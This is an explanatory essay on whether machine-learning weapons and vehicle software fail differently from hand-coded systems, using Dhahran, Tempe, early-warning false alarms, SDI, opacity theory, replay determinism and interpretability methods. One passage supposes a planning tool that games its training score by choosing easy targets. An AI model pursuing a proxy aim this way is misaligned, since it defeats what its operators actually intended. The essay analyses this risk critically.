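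In DASH-2, a later Air Force exercise, staff and AI tools each planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Some of the AI plans were unworkable, and the errors were subtle. If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, checking all ten takes ten minutes, which uses up much of the time saved. The Air Force had claimed a sevenfold gain in speed, with no more mistakes than people made, in an exercise earlier that year. It is unclear whether the errors in DASH-2 came from a learned model, its data or the ordinary code around it.

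### The strikes on Iran

In 2026 the United States used AI on a much larger scale in its war with Iran. Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the US had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history. The command told Manson that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. She reports that it used Anthropic's language model Claude with the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines many sources of intelligence. In her account, Claude sped up the steps that lead to a decision but did not find targets in images.

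On 11 March, senators including Chris Van Hollen and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth demanding answers about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the letter and writes that the campaign produced documented targeting errors, but does not trace any of them to an AI model. Manson's interviews establish that AI helped with the strikes, but they do not establish that it caused a mistaken strike.

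A mistaken strike could come from a wrong label, an outdated list of buildings, a copying error or an officer who approved targets too quickly. No published finding separates these causes for the Iran strikes, so the strikes are not yet evidence about how learned systems fail.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 miles an hour, with an Uber operator behind the wheel to supervise. Uber gave investigators the car's recorded data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses it to trace the software's output through the last seconds before the crash.

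The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where it would go. The NTSB does not describe the inside of the classifier, but it says that development relied on machine learning, and the labelling was almost certainly learned. The rules for predicting movement look like ordinary design decisions:

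- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally follow that lane.
- An object labelled "other" would stay where it was.
- A pedestrian had no expected destination away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing from her measured speed, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.
- If an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when it predicted a new path.

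The recorded data show how these rules worked together.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
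| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Software needs at least two positions to work out how fast something is moving. Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and a second later is 4.6 metres away. She is approaching at 1.4 metres a second and will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds, whether the software labels her "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other". In Tempe, the software started again from a single position each time the label changed. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that the woman was travelling along the lane with the traffic.

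The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second while the software checked the danger or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely. It could not, so it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.

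Another setting would have weakened the braking even without the delay. Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit, which was longer than the time left.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the others, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

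The operator was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing causes.

### Which part of the car failed?

The learned classifier failed by never labelling the woman a pedestrian. If it had labelled her one throughout, the software would have kept her earlier positions and might have predicted that she would cross. The ordinary code failed too. If it had kept those positions and used them despite the changing labels, it could have calculated that something was moving into the car's path at walking speed. Either change might have saved her, so it is hard to rank one fault above the other, as Ladkin found with the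 Patriot's clock.

The investigation identifies the rule that discarded her positions and the rule that made no allowance for jaywalking, and an engineer could change both. It doesn't explain why the labels kept changing, beyond saying that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. It therefore doesn't establish whether the training data lacked people pushing bicycles at night or the labels changed for some other reason.

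Uber already knew that pedestrians might cross between junctions. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had sometimes encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered jaywalkers. This resembles the Tornado shootdown, where the Army had test results about the danger and did not act on them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the new software correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but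 Uber ran the test itself, and the new version included other changes. The improved label suggests that the repair went beyond the prediction rules, so the test does not show how much the changes to those rules contributed.

In both the Vincennes and Tempe cases, software changed how it recorded a moving object. Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, who may then have lost track of what the aircraft had been doing, but the system kept tracking the climb correctly. In Tempe, the prediction software itself stopped using the object's earlier positions.

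The trigger was also different. Aegis changed the number once, to merge two ships' reports of the same aircraft, while Uber's classifier changed its label repeatedly within about four seconds. A rule that assumes stable labels can work well until a learned component breaks that assumption. This interaction is harder to find by checking either part alone, but hand-coded components can also break each other's assumptions, as the Patriot's two clock conversions did.

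### How many faults are ordinary bugs?

*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* gives a broader picture than the single accident in Tempe. It examined 386 problem reports from open-source projects that use machine learning. Nearly half of the real bugs affected the machine-learning components, and the rest were in the ordinary software around them. Putting a neural network in a weapon therefore adds a new source of faults, and the ordinary software remains a source too.

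The survey probably undercounts the failures that most worry critics of military AI, because it covers problems that developers noticed and reported. A network that misses a snow-covered tank because it was never trained on one may contain no bug for a developer to report. Open-source projects also differ from weapons in how people test and use them, so the same split may not hold in military systems.

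### Pursuing the wrong aim well

The military failures that Manson and Simpson describe are mostly failures of recognition. A learned system might also fail by competently pursuing an aim that its builders did not intend. If engineers trained a planning tool to maximise the number of targets struck each day, it might learn to choose parked lorries over the radars that the commander most wants destroyed, because lorries are quicker to hit. Its plans would be workable and score highly. Manson worries that commanders may similarly come to treat the number of targets struck as all that matters.

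Older weapons have a partial counterpart. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals. Its designers wanted it to attack enemy air defences, but the signal is only a proxy for that target, so a weapon of this type could home in just as effectively on a friendly radar with a matching signal. The Patriot launcher that shot down the F/A-18 also did what its automatic mode required once the crew had made it ready.

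In those cases, people wrote down the aim, and the weapon had few ways to achieve it. An engineer could list the signals that a Harpy would attack, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that such weapons behave predictably. Engineers know which score they trained the planning tool to raise, but the tool may have learned a rule that matches the score only in training. It can also combine aircraft, weapons and targets in ways that nobody thought to forbid.

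Hand-coded weapons therefore offer only a weak precedent for a system that finds its own means of pursuing the wrong aim. None of the military failures that Manson, Simpson or Breaking Defense describe is a clear example of this, so the danger in weapons is still an inference from how such systems work.

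## Was older weapons software any easier to understand?

After the crash in Tempe, investigators could identify the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions, but could not explain why the software kept relabelling her. People who regard machine learning as a new category of weapons software expect this contrast to hold generally. Americans for Responsible Innovation, making that case in April 2026, accepts that systems like Aegis and the Patriot have produced tragic accidents, but argues that their logic was "retrospectively legible", meaning engineers could work out afterwards why a given input had led to a given output.

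The group argues that learned systems are different. Nobody specifies their decision rules, which emerge from training. Their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs falls in ways that designers cannot reliably predict, and operators do not get the warning signs they learned to look for in older military software.

The argument is stronger for the settings where armed forces want to use learned systems. Aegis and the Patriot mainly detect aircraft and missiles in the sky. A learned system may have to find people and hidden vehicles on the ground, including in cities, where conditions vary far more. The more the inputs vary, the harder it is to predict where the system will be reliable. A unit may use it in conditions where it is unreliable and not find out until something goes wrong.

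The group's case is weaker where it says that neural networks are not deterministic. It contrasts them with the "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes" of older systems, a phrase it takes from a journalist. But a network with frozen weights also gives the same output for the same input, unless its designers add random choices or the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. The group relies on this when it warns that an enemy could study a system with reproducible outputs and craft inputs to fool it.

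In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) calls autonomous systems brittle because they do exactly what their instructions require and cannot use common sense when the instructions no longer suit the situation. He calls neural networks a "black box", since even their designers may not understand the structure that produces an output. He cites an experiment in which networks were shown patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines, and identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. He was troubled that the mistakes were so unlike human ones, which makes it hard for a person to predict when the next will occur.

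Scharre applies the idea of brittleness to autonomous systems in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes his warning that systems pushed beyond the bounds of their programming may fail badly, and applies it to machine learning, but the everyday examples in his study include telephone menus and an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m. He also writes that both neural networks and complex rule-based systems can become too complex for their users, or even their designers, to understand. He thinks neural networks have this problem to a greater degree.

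People who doubt that failures of learned systems are a new category can point to older weapons software. Before learned systems, large hand-coded programs had grown too complex for their makers to understand, and early-warning systems had received inputs that nobody planned for. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from understanding any weapon, whether its rules were written by hand or learned.

### Programs without a theory

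Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained about incomprehensible military software in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He began with a program he thought people could understand, Mathlab, which solved problems in applied mathematics using methods that came from explicit theories. A user who thought an answer was wrong had either found a programming error or disagreed with a particular piece of mathematics, and could argue about it on those terms.

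Weizenbaum called many of the programs that governments and armed forces relied on "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". His examples included Pentagon war games and systems that selected targets in Vietnam. An officer who doubted one of those targets had no theory to check it against. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody was responsible any longer for the machine's output.

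Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, has a chapter called "Incomprehensible programs". The University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn’t do*, which summarises his views, lists battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted to keep away from computers. It illustrates his reasoning with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move.

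Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg examined the causes of this incomprehensibility in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). Most of the computer scientists she spoke to had a favourite example ready, often a large operating system. She blamed deadlines that left no time for documentation, users who kept changing their requirements, and programmers who moved to other projects as soon as a system ran. After years of such changes, she wrote, some systems could not really be said to have authors.

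Rosenberg also quotes a 1979 lecture in Vienna in which Weizenbaum said that most large systems then in use "simply are not logically deterministic systems in any useful sense of the term". Their programs were deterministic on paper. He meant that what a large system did depended so much on the circumstances of its use that nobody could treat the program text as a full description of it.

This evidence is expert testimony, and two of the main witnesses were a professor and his student. Neither measured how well anyone understood a particular weapon, or traced an accident to a program that no one could follow. But they were describing hand-coded software, decades before armed forces had much machine learning, and their complaint is very similar to the one critics now make about neural networks.

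### The missile shield that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to develop it, and appointed a panel to advise on the computing. David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, resigned from that panel in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation.

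He begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. The behaviour of a bridge or an amplifier follows continuous functions, so a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Engineers can check a limited number of cases and trust the ones in between. They can't do this with a program, because one changed condition can send it down a different branch. A program also has too many possible states to test them all. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions give about a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

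Programmers can divide the work into small modules, and Parnas thought that a person could analyse a well-made module completely. But the interactions between modules involve more conditions than anyone can hold in mind. Most programmers worked by imagining what the computer would do, step by step. Parnas wrote that in large systems that respond to several things at once, this method produced programs "that nobody can understand completely".

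Parnas said that trial and error made much software reliable enough to use. Companies released a program when the rate of new errors had slowed to a level that managers would accept, and users found many of the remaining errors. The armed forces did the same. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and Parnas had heard of or seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

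SDI would have removed the chance to learn this way. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before anyone could repair the program. The designers would not know how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Parnas pointed out that fire-control software must rely on assumptions about its targets to recognise objects and filter out noise. He expected "subtle but fatal errors" if those assumptions were wrong. This is much the same danger as distribution shift, although the software had no training data.

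Not everyone accepted that such software was impossible. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) said only that it might be impossible. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the artificial-intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas's practical answer was that the programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and that a proof needs a trustworthy specification, which SDI did not have. These obstacles don't refute the note, because a task can be far beyond current methods without being impossible.

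Later experience suggests that effort helps, within limits. According to Scharre, large teams at NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, which had about 500,000 lines of code. He doubts that anyone could do the same for the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million. The best ordinary testing leaves between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the F-35. Most would probably never matter in flight, but nobody would know beforehand which ones would.

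Parnas also distrusted the artificial intelligence of his day, although people wrote all of its rules. Researchers asked experts for their rules of thumb, put them into a program, and added another rule whenever the program got a case wrong. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote, and he trusted such programs even less than badly organised ordinary ones.

Critics of learned systems can therefore cite Parnas as well. He thought that patching a program case by case made its behaviour hard to predict. Training also corrects errors case by case, but it makes vastly more corrections, and no person chooses what each one should be. His reasoning is grounds to distrust neural networks at least as much as the expert systems of 1985.

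Networks do complicate his contrast between software and physical engineering. The score that a typical network computes is a continuous function of the image, which on his account should rule out hidden surprises, but adversarial examples are such surprises. In places the function is so steep that a change too small to see alters the score enough to flip the label. Engineers cannot check the steepness everywhere because a large image has far too many possible variations.

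SDI never produced the shield that Reagan described, so nobody tested Parnas's forecast. The forecast is good evidence that a leading software engineer did not think people could fully understand a large piece of weapons software before its first use. He said much less about whether investigators could explain a single failure after it happened, which is what Americans for Responsible Innovation means by "legible".

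### The moon and the clouds

The best-known cases of weapons technology receiving input its designers had not prepared it for involve early-warning systems. On 5 October 1960, an American radar station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith retells the story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The radar was picking up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

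A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return. If the radar has sent more pulses by then, it may match the echo to one of those and calculate a distance at which a missile could plausibly be. The same calculation can be correct for an object within the radar's normal range.

Smith used the case to explain why a correct program can still be dangerous. Programmers work from a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification based on that model, so it cannot show that the model includes everything that matters, such as the moon.

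The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He later said he had reasoned that a real attack would not begin with so few missiles, and much of the story rests on his account. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who studied the Russian warning system, explained the probable cause in *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001). The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the sensor.

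The satellite system's designers knew that reflected sunlight could be mistaken for a missile. To avoid this, they placed the satellites to view the missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against dark space. But they missed one particular set of conditions in which sunlight could still cause a false alarm.

Both alarms suggest that older systems also met inputs their engineers had not planned for. In each case people caught the mistake because they knew things the system did not take into account, such as where Khrushchev was or how a nuclear war would probably start. Neither was purely a software failure, since the radar and the satellite's sensor also contributed.

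The two cases do, however, support the view that older software was easier to understand. Once investigators had found the causes, they could state them in a few words: the moon in one case and sunlight on clouds in the other. The moon's position is predictable years ahead, so engineers could write a rule to deal with it. If a network has learned some mixture of vegetation, shadow and sensor noise, it is harder to say what rule would correct it, and an investigator might not be able to put the mixture into words.

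### Secrecy

The public can see less of the F-22's navigation software than of many neural networks. Anyone can download some networks and inspect every weight, but the Air Force has never published the code that failed near the International Date Line.

Secrecy now covers learned systems too. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, points out in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that classification keeps independent researchers from the data they would need to evaluate military AI, and that the US government can use the state secrets privilege to shield it from lawsuits. Even the Pentagon's strategy for speeding up its use of AI has classified annexes. Sullivan also cites Israel's AI tools, which helped raise the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. How well those tools perform is unknown and hotly debated.

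Access to source code or weights would not settle every question, because armed forces often lack reliable information about what they hit. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and identified confirmation bias as a recurring problem. If a commander never finds out that a target was wrong, nobody can discover the mistake by inspecting the code or weights.

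Secrecy leaves outsiders in much the same position with either sort of weapon, but a government can decide to end it, so it doesn't show that the two are equally hard to understand. Once GAO's staff had access to the Patriot's software, they could explain the failure as a loss of precision in converting the clock's time. Staff with the same access to a neural network's weights might still not know why it had classified a jet as a missile.

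### Unread code and unreadable weights

*The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), a paper on scientific simulations by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for trusting the result. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if the person, being human, could never know all of this.

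Humphreys's definition makes opacity depend on the observer. Rosenberg took a similar view in 1980, when she wrote that incomprehensibility is not a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it but baffling to the analysts who have to change it. Patriot crews could operate their batteries without knowing how the clock worked, while a programmer who understood the clock might not know how crews used the system.

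Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: owners keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and machine-learning methods, at the scale where they are useful, do not work in steps that suit human reasoning. The table applies her distinction to weapons.

| Source of opacity | Remedy for hand-coded software | Remedy for a learned system |
|---|---|---|
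| Secrecy | Give investigators access | Give investigators access |
| Lack of technical skill | Bring in people who can read code | Bring in specialists, who may still be unable to explain the weights |
| Method and scale | More readers, smaller modules, better documents | No established remedy for large networks |

Burrell applied her third category to machine learning, but scale alone can make hand-coded software opaque to one person. Someone who read one line of code every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to read the F-35's 20 million lines, and would have forgotten most of them by the end. Fourteen people could read the code in a year. As Parnas warned, they would not understand every interaction, but each could explain some part of the code to the others.

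At the same speed, a network with a billion weights would take one person nearly 700 years, or 700 people one year. Those people could report little more than that a certain weight is 0.0137, for example, and that the program multiplies it by the output of an earlier step. A line of code that compares an aircraft's speed with 500 knots refers to speed, and somebody had a reason for choosing 500, whereas the weight is 0.0137 only because that was its value when training stopped.

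Florian Boge drew a related distinction in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022) between being unable to follow how a model gets from its input to its output and not knowing what it has learned from the data. Boge argued that deep learning adds the second problem, which older computer simulations did not have in the same way because scientists wrote the equations themselves.

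The chess computer Deep Blue shows the difference fairly well. It searched so many positions that no person could retrace the whole path to a move, but its engineers knew which features of a position counted because they had chosen them. When a neural network misclassifies a jet as a missile, its engineers can repeat the arithmetic exactly and still not know which features of the jet mattered.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The Patriot's stored approximation of 0.1 was not self-explanatory either, and Skeel had to ask people what the program did with it. Programmers sometimes adjust a number until the tests pass and leave no record of why it works. The patchwork programs Weizenbaum described were full of fixes that, as he put it, did not even pretend to have a theoretical foundation. A hand-coded system made largely of such fixes would have some of Boge's second kind of opacity,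 whereas a learned system with three weights would have hardly any.

The shuttle suggests that enough effort can produce at least a very high degree of control over half a million lines of hand-written code, although finding errors isn't quite the same as understanding the software. Having more people read the weights of a large network, by contrast, would achieve almost nothing. Investigators need tools that translate the weights into terms they can check, such as turrets or grass, and interpretability researchers are trying to build them.

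Nobody has shown that such a translation always exists. If the rule inside a network has no description short enough for people to grasp, even unlimited staff would not find one, and the network would be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. If a description does exist, people may find it with better tools, and the network differs from older software in how much effort it takes to understand. Boge's second dimension is therefore a good reason to think networks are opaque in a new way, but it doesn't establish whether they must remain so.

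### "Functioning exactly as designed"

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's algorithm in Ukraine was "functioning exactly as designed, on inputs it was not designed for". That description marks a new category of failure only if it doesn't also fit older software failures, such as that of the Patriot at Dhahran, which had been running for 100 hours.

The second half fits Dhahran well. Alpha Battery ran its Patriot system for longer, and against faster targets, than it was designed for.

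The first half fits less well. Storing 0.1 in 24 bits was a fairly deliberate choice, and the rounding followed from it. But if Skeel is right, the battery failed because the program mixed two conversions of the clock, which nobody had designed it to do. Running for 100 hours is also not difficult for a computer, and the unusual conditions only exposed a mistake that an engineer would recognise on sight. Thule fits better, because the equipment there apparently handled echoes as its designers had intended, but they had not allowed for echoes from the moon.

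The sentence also fits learned systems poorly, including the one it was written about. The group itself says that engineers train these systems and that the decision rules emerge, so there is no design for the rules to follow exactly. Engineers designed the training procedure and chose the images. If Maven learned to expect tanks on dusty yellow ground, nobody had asked for that, and engineers who knew about it would probably have called it a defect.

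Whether snow-covered tanks were inputs the system "was not designed for" depends on what "designed" means. If it means "trained", the description is true, because the training images included no snow-covered tanks. But the system's users wanted it to find tanks, including those in Ukraine, so if "designed" means "intended", the algorithm failed at the job people had given it.

The cases differ more clearly in whether anyone could have found the limit beforehand. Alpha Battery passed the point of failure without anyone there noticing, as the group fears will happen with learned systems. But an engineer could have calculated its 20-hour limit in advance, whereas no one could have worked out from the weights of a network trained in Afghanistan how much snow it would tolerate. The Americans discovered it was failing by using it in Ukraine.

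## Can a learned failure be traced and repaired like a bug?

GAO's staff independently checked the Army's explanation of the Patriot failure at Dhahran, tracing the failure to instructions in the assembly code and recalculating the Army's correction. They also interviewed the officials who maintained the software, obtained documents on the specific changes to it, and intercepted simulated Scuds at the test facility in Huntsville to learn how the system worked in use. The review took about seven months, and GAO credits three main contributors, one of them a computer scientist.

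Suppose a neural network had been classifying targets for the battery and had labelled a friendly jet a missile. Investigators would again want to reproduce the mistake, find its cause and check the repair. They could probably reproduce it easily, but the other two steps would be much harder.

### Replaying the wrong label

A classifier with frozen weights is mostly deterministic, despite the common claim that neural networks are not, so investigators can usually replay its output. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the outputs of AI models, describes the simplest case, where the model, software and device are all fixed. A checker can then rerun the model and test whether the numbers match exactly.

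Replaying a failure requires a recording of the input. The Patriot's code was deterministic, but nobody could replay its failure on the night of the attack because Alpha Battery had no data recorder running. A network with a good recorder would be easier to replay than the Patriot was.

There are two exceptions, sampling and numerical variation. Sampling mainly affects language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If "jet" has a probability of 0.6 and "missile" 0.4, the software will pick "missile" in about four runs out of ten. Engineers can turn sampling off by setting the software to always pick the most probable token. An ordinary image classifier doesn't sample, since it outputs the label with the highest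 score.

Numerical variation comes from rounding, as the Patriot's timing error did. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition affects the result, and different chips or programs may add in different orders.

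Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reported a test in which a large language model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with sampling switched off, and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the number of requests that the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

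Rounding matters most when a model writes a long answer, because one changed word can alter everything after it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy didn't vary at all on that test, and varied only slightly on others.

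A classifier on a drone or missile makes one short calculation per image, so rounding is less likely to affect the result. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on four cheap computers with three types of ARM processor. All 1,000 outputs were identical on all four machines when they used the same kind of software backend. Switching the backend on one machine changed every output slightly but none of the labels. Converting the network to 8-bit whole numbers removed even these small differences.

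In one of the researchers' trials, the software accepted an instruction to use a certain backend and then silently used another. The system therefore has to log what actually ran, not just the settings someone requested. The researchers also cite earlier work in which specially constructed images received different labels on different processors, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels might still be hard to replay on a machine with a different processor.

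Engineers are reducing these exceptions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a method that, unlike the earlier fix for language models, gives identical results on different types of graphics chip. An armed force that wants to be able to replay failures can specify recorders, version logs and fixed arithmetic when it buys a system.

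### From the output to its cause

Replay shows that the network labels this jet a missile, but not why. However, an investigator with the network can experiment by changing the input thousands of times to see when the label flips. That is an advantage over the Patriot case, where Ladkin had to reason about what the system would have done with a different clock.

A human auditor cannot judge a learned model just by reading its code, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). Researchers instead use attribution maps, trace outputs to training examples, and analyse the network's internal features.

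An attribution map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a neural network's output. One way to make the map is to cover parts of the image and run the network again. Suppose a photograph gets a tank score of 0.95. If the score falls to 0.90 with the vehicle covered and to 0.30 with the grass covered, the network depends mostly on the grass.

Such maps can mislead even if every calculation is right. Suppose a network outputs "tank" whenever an image contains either grass or a gun barrel. If an image contains both, covering only one of them doesn't change the output, so the map would suggest that neither mattered. A covered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the grey patch itself. And a map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there, which could be grass, a shadow or the marks of the vehicle's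 tracks.

Li and colleagues, for example, used methods of this sort on radar images of military vehicles to estimate how much the ground contributed. Shaya tested the background's role more directly by removing it. The network did use the background, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points of accuracy lost in new scenes. By this measure, the background accounted for about a tenth of the failure, though that estimate may be too low.

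Tracing an output to training examples addresses a different question, which is where the network picked up the mistake. The most direct method is to remove an example, train the network again and see whether the mistake disappears. This costs far too much to do for every example, so researchers estimate the result from the slopes of the error. In the simplest version, one training step on example z changes the error on a misclassified image x by about

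−η × [g₁(z)g₁(x) + … + gₖ(z)gₖ(x)]

Here η is the step size, k is the number of weights, and g₁(z) is the rate at which the error on z changes with the first weight. If the result is positive, training on z made the network worse at x, so z is a possible cause of the failure.

In the small radar classifier, for example, the correction for one misread airliner lowered the weight on speed by 0.108. That change alone lowered the sum behind the score by 0.108 for every track with a rescaled speed of 1, and by 0.054 for every track with a rescaled speed of 0.5. If one of those tracks was a military jet that the classifier later called civil, the correction for the airliner was part of the cause.

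The estimate is reliable for one small step, but training a large network takes a great many steps, and the slopes change along the way. It also works badly when many examples together cause a mistake. If 1,000 photographs show tanks on grass, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The failure in Ukraine was even harder to trace this way, because it came from a lack of images of tanks in snow rather than from any image in the training set.

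Better records would partly help investigators trace a learned failure. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose builders provide tools for re-running and checking any step of its main training on ordinary hardware. An investigator with such tools could confirm which data went into a step and how that step changed the weights, but not what the new weights represent.

The third approach examines the numbers inside the network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second model to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "grass texture". Then they trace how active features affect one another and the final score, and call the result a circuit. To test the explanation, they switch a feature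 off. If switching off "grass texture" changes the label from "tank" to "truck", that feature helped cause the original label.

This comes closest to what GAO did, because it offers a mechanism someone can check. But the rewritten version reproduces the network's activity only approximately, and the cause of a mistake may lie in the part it leaves out. The names given to features are also guesses based on examples. A feature called "grass texture" might respond to any fine pattern, including sensor noise. In that case, an engineer who added training photographs of bare ground would have fixed the wrong thing.

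The radar experiments used research datasets, not a weapon in service. The public accounts of Maven's failures and of the Air Force's target-recognition test include no analysis of this kind. Investigators can often locate a learned failure broadly enough to act on it, as the Americans did in Ukraine when they decided they needed new images. For a single wrong label, they can find inputs that change the answer and perhaps a feature that contributed to it, but they have no reliable method for finding the whole cause. Large networks therefore currently do worse than the Patriot did on the second of the five tests.

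### What a new version gets wrong

If a programmer corrects one threshold, the rest of the program stays the same. Engineers usually repair a network by adding examples and training it again, which can change nearly every weight. Even if the new version makes fewer mistakes overall, it can fail on cases that the old one got right, which researchers call negative flips.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how often replacing one image classifier with another introduces new errors. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their starting weights. Both classified 78.3 percent of the test photographs correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent. If those disagreements split evenly between corrections and new errors, replacing one copy with the other would correct about 52 photographs in every 1,000 and misclassify another 52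 that had been right. Replacing an old network with a much more accurate one still introduced new errors on about 3 percent of the photographs.

They then tried to prevent the flips by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. In a test with a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.44 percent of all images to 2.35 percent, with almost no change in overall error. Averaging several networks reduced them to 1.70 percent but needed about 15 times as many weights.

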